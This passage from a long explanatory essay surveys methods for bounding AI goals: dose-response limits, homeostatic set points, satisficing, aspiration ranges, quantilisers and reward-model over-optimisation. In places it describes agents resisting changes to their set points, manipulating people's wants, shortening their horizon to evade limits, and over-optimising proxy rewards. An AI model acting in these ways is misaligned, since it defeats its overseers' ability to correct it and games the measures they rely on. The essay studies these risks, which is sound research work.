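The closest thing to a working version is a program the same group wrote for recommendation feeds. *Reducing echo chamber effects* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an "allostatic regulator", a layer of code around an existing recommender that holds back a chosen kind of content when a user has recently seen a lot of it. The regulator changes what the user sees without changing how the recommender works internally.

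Each viewing adds to a load, which then fades. For viewings of equal potency, the load at time *t* is

L(*t*) = Ib · Σ e^(−λb(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the *t*ᵢ are the times of past viewings, Ib is the load that one viewing adds and λb is the speed at which it fades. If λb is zero the load never fades, and with a large enough Ib a single viewing can block that content permanently. The authors suggest this setting for hate speech. For harmless content the load can vanish at once, which amounts to no restriction. In between, they suggest a half-life of four hours for negative news articles, so that one article has little lasting effect but several in a row reduce the supply for a while.

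They tried the regulator on horror films, using a recommender trained on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings. Fifty simulated viewers watched 50 films each, one every 72 hours, choosing at random from the recommender's top 20. The recommender suggested films similar in genre and average rating to the last one watched, so one horror film tended to lead to another. Every viewer began with *From Dusk Till Dawn*, which the collection lists under horror and four other genres. As a viewer's load rose, the regulator lowered the similarity scores of horror films, so fewer reached the top 20.

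Besides an unregulated run, the main comparison used three settings. The half-lives and loads below follow from them.

| Ib | λb (per hour) | Half-life of the load | Average load if every film were horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0069 | 100 hours | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 0.0069 | 100 hours | 0.32 |
| 0.08 | 0.0035 | 198 hours | 0.32 |

Regulation reduced the share of horror films, and doubling Ib had about the same effect as halving λb, as the loads in the table would suggest. Henry and colleagues show the size of the fall only in charts, without a percentage. They ran 300 more simulations, half varying Ib from 0 to 0.3 and half varying the half-life from 0 to 300 hours. Past a certain strength of regulation, the share of horror films dropped roughly exponentially and then levelled off above zero. Henry and colleagues consider this an advantage because viewers never lose a genre completely.

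The paper's methods section gives λb per second, but the caption of its main chart gives it per hour. At 0.0069 per second, the load would halve every 100 seconds and be gone long before the next film three days later, so the caption must be right.

The simulation shows that a fading counter can make one genre appear less often in a feed. It doesn't test safe limits, because the researchers left out the pleasant a-process. Without it, a horror film has no benefit in the model, so there is no best rate and no point at which harm exceeds benefit. The researchers chose the strength of the regulator themselves, and they suggest that app developers give users dials to do the same. The simulation also didn't include anyone's opinions, although the paper presents the regulator as a remedy for echo chambers.

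The study had no human participants. The authors recommend controlled studies with users, followed by tests on live platforms, and they expect companies to worry about losing engagement and advertising revenue. They also say that sorting content of mixed genres will be one of the main practical challenges. Sorting would be harder for a general agent because its actions, unlike the films, don't come already labelled by type.

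Henry, the first author, has released a public browser extension, *DecayBlock*, that works in a similar way. It imposes a short wait before a distracting website opens. The wait grows with each visit and shrinks while the user stays away. The extension's download page shows four users and no trial results.

### Readable limits

Henry and colleagues argue that a database of curves is easier to inspect than the reward functions that other methods learn from human feedback, because an engineer could plot the curve for any behaviour and show why the agent stopped where it did. The paper itself gives this some support. Two of its values of EC50b appear to be swapped, and anyone with the equations can find the problem by checking the results by hand. A similar mistake inside a trained reward model would be much harder to find. But such a check only shows whether the limit follows from the parameters,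 not whether the parameters are right. A curve with a limit of 0.025 looks equally convincing whether the right value of EC50b is 10 or 12.4.

They also say that their method adds a time dimension to approaches built for one-off decisions, such as written constitutions and moral graphs drawn from surveys. This is probably its best feature. Because the after-effects fade, a single entry in the database can distinguish five reminders in an hour from five in a year, whereas a plain list of caps would need a separate rule for each pattern.

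Henry and colleagues say that their simulation code could wrap around the outputs of almost any machine-learning system, as an additional safeguard that does not fully guarantee safety. They were more ambitious in the preprint's abstract, where they looked forward to an AI that learns "whether the decisions it makes are right or wrong". In the published abstract, they claim a solution only for repeatable behaviours, but they still say that the method "solves" the paperclip maximiser scenario. That is too strong, since a paperclip-making agent appears in the paper only as a story.

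### Fitting a limit that people already knew

The paperclip demonstration is circular if taken as evidence that the method can discover safe limits. Henry and colleagues fitted the parameters using the office's needs and, in effect, the limit itself, because they looked for parameters that gave a "sensible" limit and judged for themselves what was sensible. A designer with the same knowledge could have entered 0.015 and 0.025 directly into the database without using the equations.

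Setting the parameters by hand is reasonable for a seed behaviour. Somebody has to supply the first examples, much as people label photographs before a program can learn to recognise cats, and Henry and colleagues say openly that they are showing how a person can program a value by hand. A test of the method would need behaviours whose limits it had not been given. People could set parameters for a hundred behaviours, hide twenty of them, have the system estimate those twenty from the other eighty, and compare its limits with the hidden ones. Henry and colleagues report no such test, and one seed behaviour is too few to run it.

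They propose measuring the parameters by asking people how they feel at intervals through the day, perhaps with brain scans as well, and they acknowledge that little research has measured how fast emotional responses fade. As a start, the group tracked the thoughts and moods of 22 people around their use of pornography (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025). Measurements like these could remove the circularity, because the parameters would no longer be derived from the limit the designer hoped to see. For an AI system, though, researchers would have to measure how people respond to something a machine does for them or to them, which may differ from how they respond to their own habits.

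No one has shown that an agent can use the database, either. The paper's simulations track a person's mood as clips arrive on a schedule, and no program decides whether to make another clip. Henry and colleagues suggest trying the method on Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each skill it learns as a piece of code. Each skill could have its own best rate and limit. They also imagine agents with different value systems competing in a tournament.

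As of October 2026, there was no known published reply to the paper and no known test of it by another group. Henry now works on attention training for submarine operators at the University of Western Australia, which lists no later alignment paper among his recent publications.

### An agent that knows it is bounded

Henry and colleagues allow that one scale of pleasure and pain may not be enough. A behaviour could have a separate curve for each emotion, and the agent would obey the lowest limit. If a daily news digest stopped being satisfying after eight items but began to cause anxiety after three, the agent would send no more than three.

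They then caution that once an agent works out that its behaviour is bounded in this way, it "might recalibrate its behavior to prioritize short-term outcomes". They don't explain how that would happen, but their warning about short simulations suggests one way. An agent that judged its actions over only the next hour would miss most of the delayed harm, so the limit would seem further away.

Their remedy is for designers to build in a priority for long-term welfare over immediate gains. This might work, but it leaves the designers with part of the value-loading problem. The curves were supposed to make the agent take the long view, but now the agent must already value long-term welfare to use them properly.

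Henry and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could defeat the model's purpose in other ways. Besides the familiar example of electrodes in people's brains, they cite a case where researchers inverted a drug-discovery model to design lethal toxins. They warn that a similar inversion of their own model could be catastrophic, and they call for better security and more research into what causes human emotional responses.

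Henry and colleagues also admit that people rarely repeat one behaviour at a constant rate while everything else stays the same. Coffee and energy drinks might each be within their own limits and still keep someone awake when taken together. Algorithm 1 would miss this because it gives every behaviour a separate curve. The researchers propose analysing several behaviours at once, which they say would require a more accurate understanding of both individual and group psychology. Moods also spread between people, and the same small change can affect two people very differently. A limit that suits one office worker may therefore be wrong for a colleague, even if the agent has identified the behaviour correctly.

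## Goals that can be satisfied

Henry and colleagues keep an agent that maximises, but change the curve it maximises. Other researchers would change the form of the goal so that the agent can achieve it and stop. In the office example, the goal would be to have five clips in the drawer. This takes into account the clips already there, which the hormetic model does not. If the agent finds five unused clips in the drawer, it has no reason to make a sixth.

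### Good enough

The oldest proposal of this kind comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who combined "satisfy" and "suffice" into "satisfice". A satisficer sets a standard, then goes through its options and takes the first one that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for a better one.

Simon was thinking about the limits of computation. His Nobel lecture, Simon (1978), *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes two ways to handle a decision that is too complicated to calculate. Analysts can simplify the problem until a computer can find the best answer to the simplified version. Or they can keep more of the real problem and settle for an answer that is good enough.

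Simon also doubted that real firms maximise. He said nobody had directly observed them matching marginal cost to marginal revenue, as the theory requires. Demand curves don't settle the question either, because many rules of choice, some of them irrational, lead people to buy less of a thing when its price rises, as the economist Gary Becker had pointed out. Large organisations can apparently get a lot done without maximising, which gives some reason to hope that machines can too.

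Satisficing is a weak limit on repetition, though. An agent told to get at least five clips will accept five, but it will also accept five million. Simon's rule limits the search for a plan but not the size of the result, so if the first acceptable plan is to build a factory, the agent builds one. Whether a satisficer would remain a satisficer is a separate dispute. A set point fixes the problem of excess clips by counting too many as a failure too.

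### Reward for closing a gap

Living bodies keep temperature, blood sugar and much else near set points, a process biologists call homeostasis. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper derives the reward from the state of the body, whereas reinforcement learning models usually take it as given.

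They describe that state as a point H, with one coordinate *h*ᵢ for each regulated variable, and the set point as another point H\*. The drive is a measure of the distance between them:

D(H) = ( Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/*m*).

An outcome K, such as a meal, moves the body from H to H + K. Its reward is the fall in drive:

*r*(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

If *m* and *n* are both 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance (the paper mistakenly gives 1). Keramati and Gutkin prefer *n* > *m* > 1, because the model then reproduces four patterns from animal experiments. A meal is more rewarding when it is bigger, and also when the animal is hungrier. A pressing need makes unrelated rewards less attractive. Animals prefer the less risky of two options with the same average reward.

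An office agent could use the same rule. Suppose the office needs five clips and four envelopes, has neither, and can get each only in packs of two. Setting *n* to 4 and *m* to 2 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Clips | Envelopes | Drive | Reward for two more clips | Reward for two more envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.7 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
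| 4 | 2 | 4.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 | −8.0 | −3.1 |

An agent that always takes the larger reward alternates between getting clips and envelopes, starting with clips. At four of each, another pack of clips earns nothing because the office would go from one clip short to one clip over. The pack after that reduces the reward by 8.0, whereas the first pack increased it by 11.3.

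The formula also implies a safe limit that nobody chose. It treats a surplus and a shortage of the same size as equally bad, so an office with ten clips is as badly off as one with none. For any agent that starts from zero, the safe limit is therefore twice the set point. This symmetry may be harmless for paperclips but would be dangerous for sleeping pills, where a designer would have to make the drive rise much faster above the set point than below it.

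When one need is pressing, the model reduces the penalties for excess elsewhere as well as the rewards. This is another feature that suits an animal, which does well to concentrate on its worst problem, but is worrying in a machine. The penalty for going from six clips to eight is 8.0 when the envelopes are in place, but only 2.3 when all four are missing. If the office were twenty envelopes short, the penalty would be about 0.1. An office agent with one very pressing need would therefore have little to deter it from collecting far too many clips.

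Keramati and Gutkin prove that collecting the most reward is the same as staying closest to the set point over time, provided that the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an agent that made a thousand surplus clips on Monday and melted them down on Friday would earn the same total as one that stopped at five. With discounting, Monday's penalty outweighs Friday's reward, so making the surplus clips lowers the total. Discounting did not stop an agent with a fixed reward per clip, but the limit here depends on it.

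The agent also has to measure the right thing. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water they could taste, but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to judge what a drink or a meal will do for them. They suggest that saccharin appeals to animals because it tastes as if it will meet a need, even though it doesn't. Similarly, if an office agent's clips fell behind the drawer, where its camera can't see them, it would still count zero and carry on.

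### More than optimising less

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI systems should have many needs of this kind at once. He contrasts this with mild optimisation, in which an agent pursues its goal less hard. A mild optimiser might stop at five clips because a sixth isn't worth the effort, but it would take more if they were free. A homeostatic agent with a target of five would refuse the free clips, and if someone left twenty in the drawer, it would try to get rid of fifteen.

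His reason is that an excess of most biological goods damages the very need it was meant to serve. Overheating is a failure to keep warm properly, and it would be a failure even if it had no effect on anything else. He suggests a score along these lines:

U = − Σ *w*ᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ\*)²,

where *w*ᵢ is the importance of each need. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of 4 costs 16, while four gaps of 1 cost only 4 altogether. The agent therefore works on whatever is furthest from its target, allowing for the weights, and has less and less to gain as everything comes right. Once all its needs are close to their set points, it can rest.

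Pihlakas also applies the principle to safety. A machine that had to be completely certain it had never harmed anyone could use unlimited resources on checking, so some level of certainty should count as enough. He reports that workforce-planning software he built with balanced objectives like these has kept working for 15 years. This is useful experience with balancing objectives but weak evidence about safety, because planning software doesn't usually carry out its own plans.

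He claims only that homeostasis is necessary. When a commenter objected that a lazy agent might build a tireless copy of itself to guard its paperclips, he agreed, and replied that a safe system needs several properties together. Telling a system its set points is not enough either. He and his colleagues found that language models given such goals often started well and then drifted into maximising a single one.

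### Surplus and shortage

Giving an agent several objectives does not help if it simply adds them up. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that a fixed weighted sum of rewards is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. The agent can then neglect any objective as long as it gains enough on another to make up the loss. Pihlakas objects that twice the normal amount of food does not make up for having nothing to drink.

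A simple case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an agent can provide four meals and four drinks, nine meals and no drinks, or 25 meals and no drinks.

| Rule | 4 meals, 4 drinks | 9 meals, 0 drinks | 25 meals, 0 drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller of the two | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gaps from a set point of 4 each | 0 | −41 | −457 |

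The square root is a concave function, so each extra meal adds less utility than the one before. Under it, the nine meals score lower than the alternative but the 25 score higher, so more meals are needed to make up for neglecting drinks, but enough meals still can. A concave function with a ceiling would do better, because no number of meals could then add more than a fixed amount.

The third rule, maximin, scores an outcome only by its worst-off need, so a surplus in one need cannot make up for a shortage in another. But this also means that improving any other need doesn't raise the score. If there is nothing to drink, nine meals score the same as none. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a softer version with a "temperature" that controls how much the worst-off need dominates.

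*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also describes smooth versions of such rules, and argues that many goals with several objectives cannot be expressed as an ordinary reward, which depends only on the present situation and act. One way to soften the minimum is to average the needs after weighting each by e^(−α·level), so that low levels count for more. With needs at 9 and 1, the score is about 3.5 when α is 0.1 and almost exactly 1 when α is 1. Oddly, with α at 1 and one need stuck at 1, raising the other from 2 to 9 lowers the score from 1.27 to 1.00. This penalty on excess, which a designer might welcome, disappears once the neglected need catches up.

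Researchers have brought these methods into AI safety. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a paper by Peter Vamplew and colleagues on agents that have little impact on their surroundings, and another paper, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several objectives with separate safety constraints. It uses a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule, which concentrates on the largest weighted shortfall, and applies it only to policies that satisfy the constraints. Among those policies, the rule can still reach every trade-off in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse.

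However, balancing goals does not give an agent a stopping point. An agent that maximised whichever was smaller, its number of clips or its number of envelopes, would cover the Earth in equal quantities of both. Pihlakas therefore distinguishes balancing needs against each other from keeping each need near its target. Of the four rules in the table, only the last does both.

### Aiming for a range

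A set point is a single value, but people are often content with anything in a range. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) build agents around such ranges, which they call aspirations. In one of their examples, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent looks for a way of acting whose expected results fall within the acceptable set, without ever combining fruit and money into one score.

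The work is part of SatisfIA, a project on non-maximising agents led by Jobst Heitzig, one of the paper's authors. Its main technical problem is how to pass the target range from one step to the next. Suppose an agent should finish the day with four to six clips, and can make up to five in the morning and five more in the afternoon. For each choice, it works out the lowest and highest totals it could still reach. If it makes three clips in the morning, the total can end anywhere from three to eight. The target range of four to six fits inside that, so the agent makes three clips and subtracts them from the target, which leaves one to three for the afternoon.

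Making no clips in the morning would leave totals from zero to five. The range of four to six no longer fits, so the algorithm slides it down to three to five. To compensate, it pairs this choice with one that moves the range up. For example, making all five clips in the morning leaves totals from five to ten, so the range slides up to five to seven. The agent then tosses a coin between the two choices, which keeps the range at four to six on average. If a range is too wide to fit, the algorithm shrinks it. With two quantities to track, the reachable totals form a triangle instead of an interval, and the algorithm slides and shrinks the range in the same way.

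Dima and colleagues prove that this works for any range that was reachable at the start, assuming that the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. The guarantee covers only the expected total, which is a serious weakness in a safe limit. Suppose a supplier delivers four clips half the time and nothing otherwise, and the agent can then make up to five itself. The algorithm keeps the target range at the same relative position within the reachable range, so the agent makes two to four clips whether or not the delivery arrives. It ends with six to eight clips if the delivery arrives and two to four if it doesn't, although it could have ended with exactly five either way. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions with less variable results, and an agent that did so might avoid the supplier.

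Satisficing is the special case in which the top of the range is the highest total the agent could reach. As the range shrinks from step to step, it may no longer include that maximum, so an agent that began as a satisficer can become more moderate.

An agent can usually reach its target range in many ways, so it can choose among them for safety. One criterion is to avoid situations from which it could throw the world into disorder if it malfunctioned. Another is to stay close to the way people normally do the task. Dima and colleagues advise against letting the agent simply optimise for any of these criteria, since that could bring back the extreme behaviour they want to prevent. They suggest that it choose at random, with safer actions more likely. Random choice without this weighting might not be enough because, as a contributor to SatisfIA observed, unsafe ways of meeting a target may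 not be rare.

The method would be hard to apply to current language models because SatisfIA assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. That rules out a single large network that has learned both. In 2024, the team described its work as exploratory and said it had no clear conclusions. The planning is also awkward because, to find out which totals are reachable in the clip example, the agent has to work out how to make as many clips as possible, a plan it must not carry out.

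### Who decides what is enough

Evolution supplied the set points for body temperature and thirst, and animals with bad ones tended to die. No comparable process has tested how many reminders or news alerts an agent should send. SatisfIA's design and Pihlakas's formula both give the agent a way to hold a limit, but a person has to choose that limit. In SatisfIA's design the user states the range, and in Pihlakas's formula somebody has to enter a set point and a weight for every need. A set point that is too high or too low can do harm. For example, an agent with a target of 50 paper clips in an office that needs five will try to replace the extras whenever someone clears them out.

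People also change their minds. Pihlakas says that a homeostatic agent should expect its set points to change, and that once its needs are satisfied, it has no strong reason to prevent new ones. He admits that the details still need work and testing. A bounded goal does not guarantee this openness. An agent that judges the future by its present target of five would see a change to 50 as creating a gap of 45, so Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals from change applies to bounded goals too. Pihlakas adds that the agent should not provoke changes either, since it could otherwise close a gap by persuading people to want what they already have.

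### Needs that collide

Squared gaps handle mild conflicts reasonably well. If an office wants five clips and four envelopes but can afford only six items, equal weights spread the shortage of three as evenly as possible. Squared gaps work badly when one need is out of reach. Reducing a gap of 90 by one unit improves the score by 179, while doing the same for a gap of 3 improves it by only 5. An agent that can make even slow progress on the large gap will therefore neglect all other needs for a long time.

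Pihlakas recognises this danger and says that the agent must sometimes give up on a need, as doctors do in triage. That seems unavoidable, but the formula can't determine which needs the agent may abandon, so somebody has to decide. It would be alarming if the agent were allowed to abandon "avoid harming people" because that need had become hard to satisfy.

A strict order of priority would protect such a need. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give algorithms that maximise a first reward, then maximise a second without reducing the first, and so on. They prove that the algorithms converge to the right policies, and use the algorithms to impose safety constraints. But the smallest gain on the first reward outranks any loss on the second, so if the first can always improve a little, the second may never count. Set points help because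 an objective that can be fully satisfied leaves room for the next.

Timing causes smaller problems. An agent that tried to keep its needs perfectly balanced at every moment would run back and forth between food and water and get little of either. Pihlakas says an agent has to plan how long it can neglect one need while it meets another.

Several agents can also interfere with each other's set points. For example, if a heater aims for 22 degrees and a cooler in the same room aims for 20, each has a modest goal that it can satisfy, yet together they could use electricity forever. Pihlakas thinks groups of agents will probably need a hierarchy of authority, with someone accountable at the top.

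### Goods without a ceiling

Some goods, such as knowledge, don't seem to have a set point beyond which more makes things worse. Pihlakas accepts that many objectives are unbounded, including instrumental ones such as saving money or guarding against future risks. For these he recommends concave functions, whose diminishing returns eventually lead the agent to turn to other things.

That answer is incomplete, as the example of the 25 meals showed. If the function rises without limit, however slowly, enough knowledge can outweigh any fixed harm to another need. The designer has to either give the function a ceiling or rule out trading the other need for knowledge. With a ceiling, further knowledge eventually counts for almost nothing. A scientist might find that hard to accept as a description of human values, but it may be a reasonable instruction for a machine.

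It is often easier to limit an activity than the good it produces. Knowledge may have no upper limit, but surveys take up people's time, and ten a day would be too many even if each one taught researchers something. Pihlakas gives a related example, the human need for novelty, which returns after it is satisfied, as hunger does, and so calls for a rate limit.

Justice may be less open-ended than it looks, at least where it consists of not wronging people. The number of wrongful convictions has a natural set point of zero and can't fall below it. But when the score depends on the squared gap from that set point, correcting the last case improves it least. Going from ten wrongful convictions to nine improves the score by 19, while going from one to none improves it by 1. An agent with other needs might well therefore leave the last person in prison.

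## Limits on how hard a system optimises

The agent that might leave an innocent person in prison would do so because its score doesn't quite match what people want from justice. A designer could correct that score, but some researchers expect every score to contain errors and think the main danger is an agent that pursues an imperfect score too hard. They would limit how hard the agent optimises, so that designers don't have to find a separate limit for each behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals as ways to reduce the risk from badly specified goals.

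A proxy reward is a score that stands in for what people want. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to an exam. Studying raises both a student's marks and their knowledge, but a student who badly needs the marks may start to cheat, which raises only the marks. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

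The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how chatbots trained on human ratings overuse stock phrases such as "Certainly!". Scoring answers one at a time can easily miss this habit.

### When the unmeasured goods run out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete score is bound to do harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy score that counts only J of the attributes, fewer than L, and raises that score as far as it can.

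Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will have dropped to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

That might be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has lower utility. (Formally, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility to or below any chosen level, however low.

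The usual reason the first condition holds is diminishing marginal utility. Without it, a fixed gain in revenue could always make up for a fixed loss of well-being, and the robot could keep trading well-being for revenue forever without making anyone worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the proxy counts only those two. The table uses starting values chosen for illustration and assumes that the two attributes in each pair move together.

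| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system increases total utility, because the users had plenty of diversity and very little of the other attributes. Beyond the middle row, the proxy keeps rising but total utility falls. To gain the final 0.14 in the proxy, the system uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. Utility stops falling at 14.14 because, under this resource rule, an attribute below zero also uses resources, so the system has no reason to make well-being negative. The example therefore illustrates the first theorem better than the second.

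A cap on a single behaviour would be hard to apply here because the system only reorders posts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The system could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, although they admit that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Or a person could keep updating the proxy so that it counts the attributes that currently do the most good per unit of resources. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5. The total would then be the highest possible, and the person would switch the system off.

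The second remedy needs a general limit on how fast the robot changes the world, so that the person can react between updates. The robot must also not destroy anything unless it gains by doing so, because if it might, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The remedy is hard to apply in practice. The person has to know how much well-being currently matters compared with revenue, but the designers left well-being out because it was so hard to measure.

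### A random choice from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, an agent that optimises only up to a point. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser instead starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take when doing the same job. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

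Suppose that, when restocking an office, clerks order between 0 and 20 boxes of paperclips, and one clerk in ten orders more than 8. If the agent's score rises with the number of boxes and *q* is 0.1, the agent will choose at random from the clerks' orders above 8. It may well order too many, but it will never order more than 20. A maximiser with the same score would order as many as it could get.

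If an ordinary worker takes action *a* with probability P(*a*), the quantiliser takes it with probability at most P(*a*)/*q*, because it only discards the worse actions and scales up the rest. This guarantees that its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level, for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought of. For example, if ordinary orders cause a disaster once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 causes it at most once in 1,000 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe.

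A quantiliser's safety depends on the distribution it samples from being mostly sound. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that a quantiliser does not do much more harm of the kinds its score leaves out than that distribution does. If it samples from the decisions of clerks who routinely over-order, it will over-order too. A smaller *q* gives better results by the score but a weaker guarantee. With *q* at one in a million, the agent could do up to a million times the ordinary harm. Quantilisers are also difficult to build. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training one an open problem.

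### Three large orders in a row

Repetition weakens the guarantee. Suppose each clerk places a large order on one day in ten, at random, and the agent's score ranks large orders highest. Large orders are then exactly the top-scoring tenth of ordinary choices, so an agent with *q* = 0.1 places one every day.

If each large order wastes £10, ordinary clerks waste £3 on average over three days and the agent wastes £30. Over T days the figures are £T and £10T. The agent's waste grows with the number of days but never exceeds ten times the ordinary level. The same limit holds for any harm that adds up, provided the harm of each act doesn't depend on earlier ones.

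Suppose that three large orders in a row fill the corridor and block the fire exit. A clerk places three large orders in a row by chance in one three-day period in a thousand, whereas the agent does so every time. In general, each decision can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1/*q*, so T decisions can multiply the probability of a whole history by up to (1/*q*)^T. For *q* = 0.1 and T = 3, the bound is 1,000, which the agent reaches in this example. After ten decisions the bound is ten billion, which is too large to offer any protection.

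Harm from repetition is mostly of the second kind, since one more order does damage only because of the orders before it. The quantiliser's guarantee is therefore weakest in the cases that most need a safe limit on repetition.

The agent could instead rank complete three-day plans and choose once from the best tenth. The best tenth would contain every plan with two or three large orders and some of the plans with one. The chance of a blocked exit would be 1 in 100, or ten times the ordinary level, which is within the original guarantee. But the agent would place only about 1.3 large orders on average instead of three, so it would give up much of the gain in its own score. It would also have to commit to the plan on the first morning, before it knew what would happen on the other days.

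Another option is to raise *q*. To keep the bound for a whole history at ten, an agent that makes three separate decisions needs a *q* of about 0.46 for each. An agent that makes a hundred needs about 0.98, so it discards only the worst 2% of ordinary actions and hardly optimises.

*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to long sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward at each step. It includes an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable time. The method assumes a form of independence between harms. A penalty that depends on the current state could still reflect earlier orders if the state included what was in the corridor, but someone would have to know that the corridor mattered.

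### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

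They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the new answers have moved from those of the original model. They took its square root, *d*, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

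R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how strong over-optimisation is. R peaks where its slope is zero. The original model scores zero, so all the gain has gone once R falls back to zero.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
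| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| *d* where the score returns to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence at the return, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

The peak corresponds to the best rate on a dose-response curve, and the return to zero to the safe limit. In this formula the ratio between the two is the same whatever α and β are, so the limit can be calculated from the peak. For example, if a best-of-*n* system did best at *n* = 100, its gold score would return to zero at about *n* = 5 million. That figure is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-*n* formula only up to 60,000 answers.

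Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger language model didn't over-optimise any faster, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They tested a KL penalty, which developers often subtract from the reward to keep a model near its starting point. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on the settings. Collecting fresh ratings during training should help more. By their formula, splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, adds β*d* log *k* to the final score, provided α and β stay the same in every round.

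Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. As in the paperclip problem, each extra sentence then earns a fixed reward, so the language model will keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same over-optimisation curve in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In these methods, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This result is some of the best evidence for limiting optimisation as a whole, because a system that can no longer exploit length may find another error in the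 score.

The 2022 experiments treated the gold model as correct, so they left out any gap between what people choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could. That warning matters more now because current models are far more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that question with a theoretical model in which the amount of data and the distance a policy may move are separate budgets. Accurate scaling laws are still a long-term aim of that work, so developers cannot yet look up how much optimisation a given set of ratings will support.

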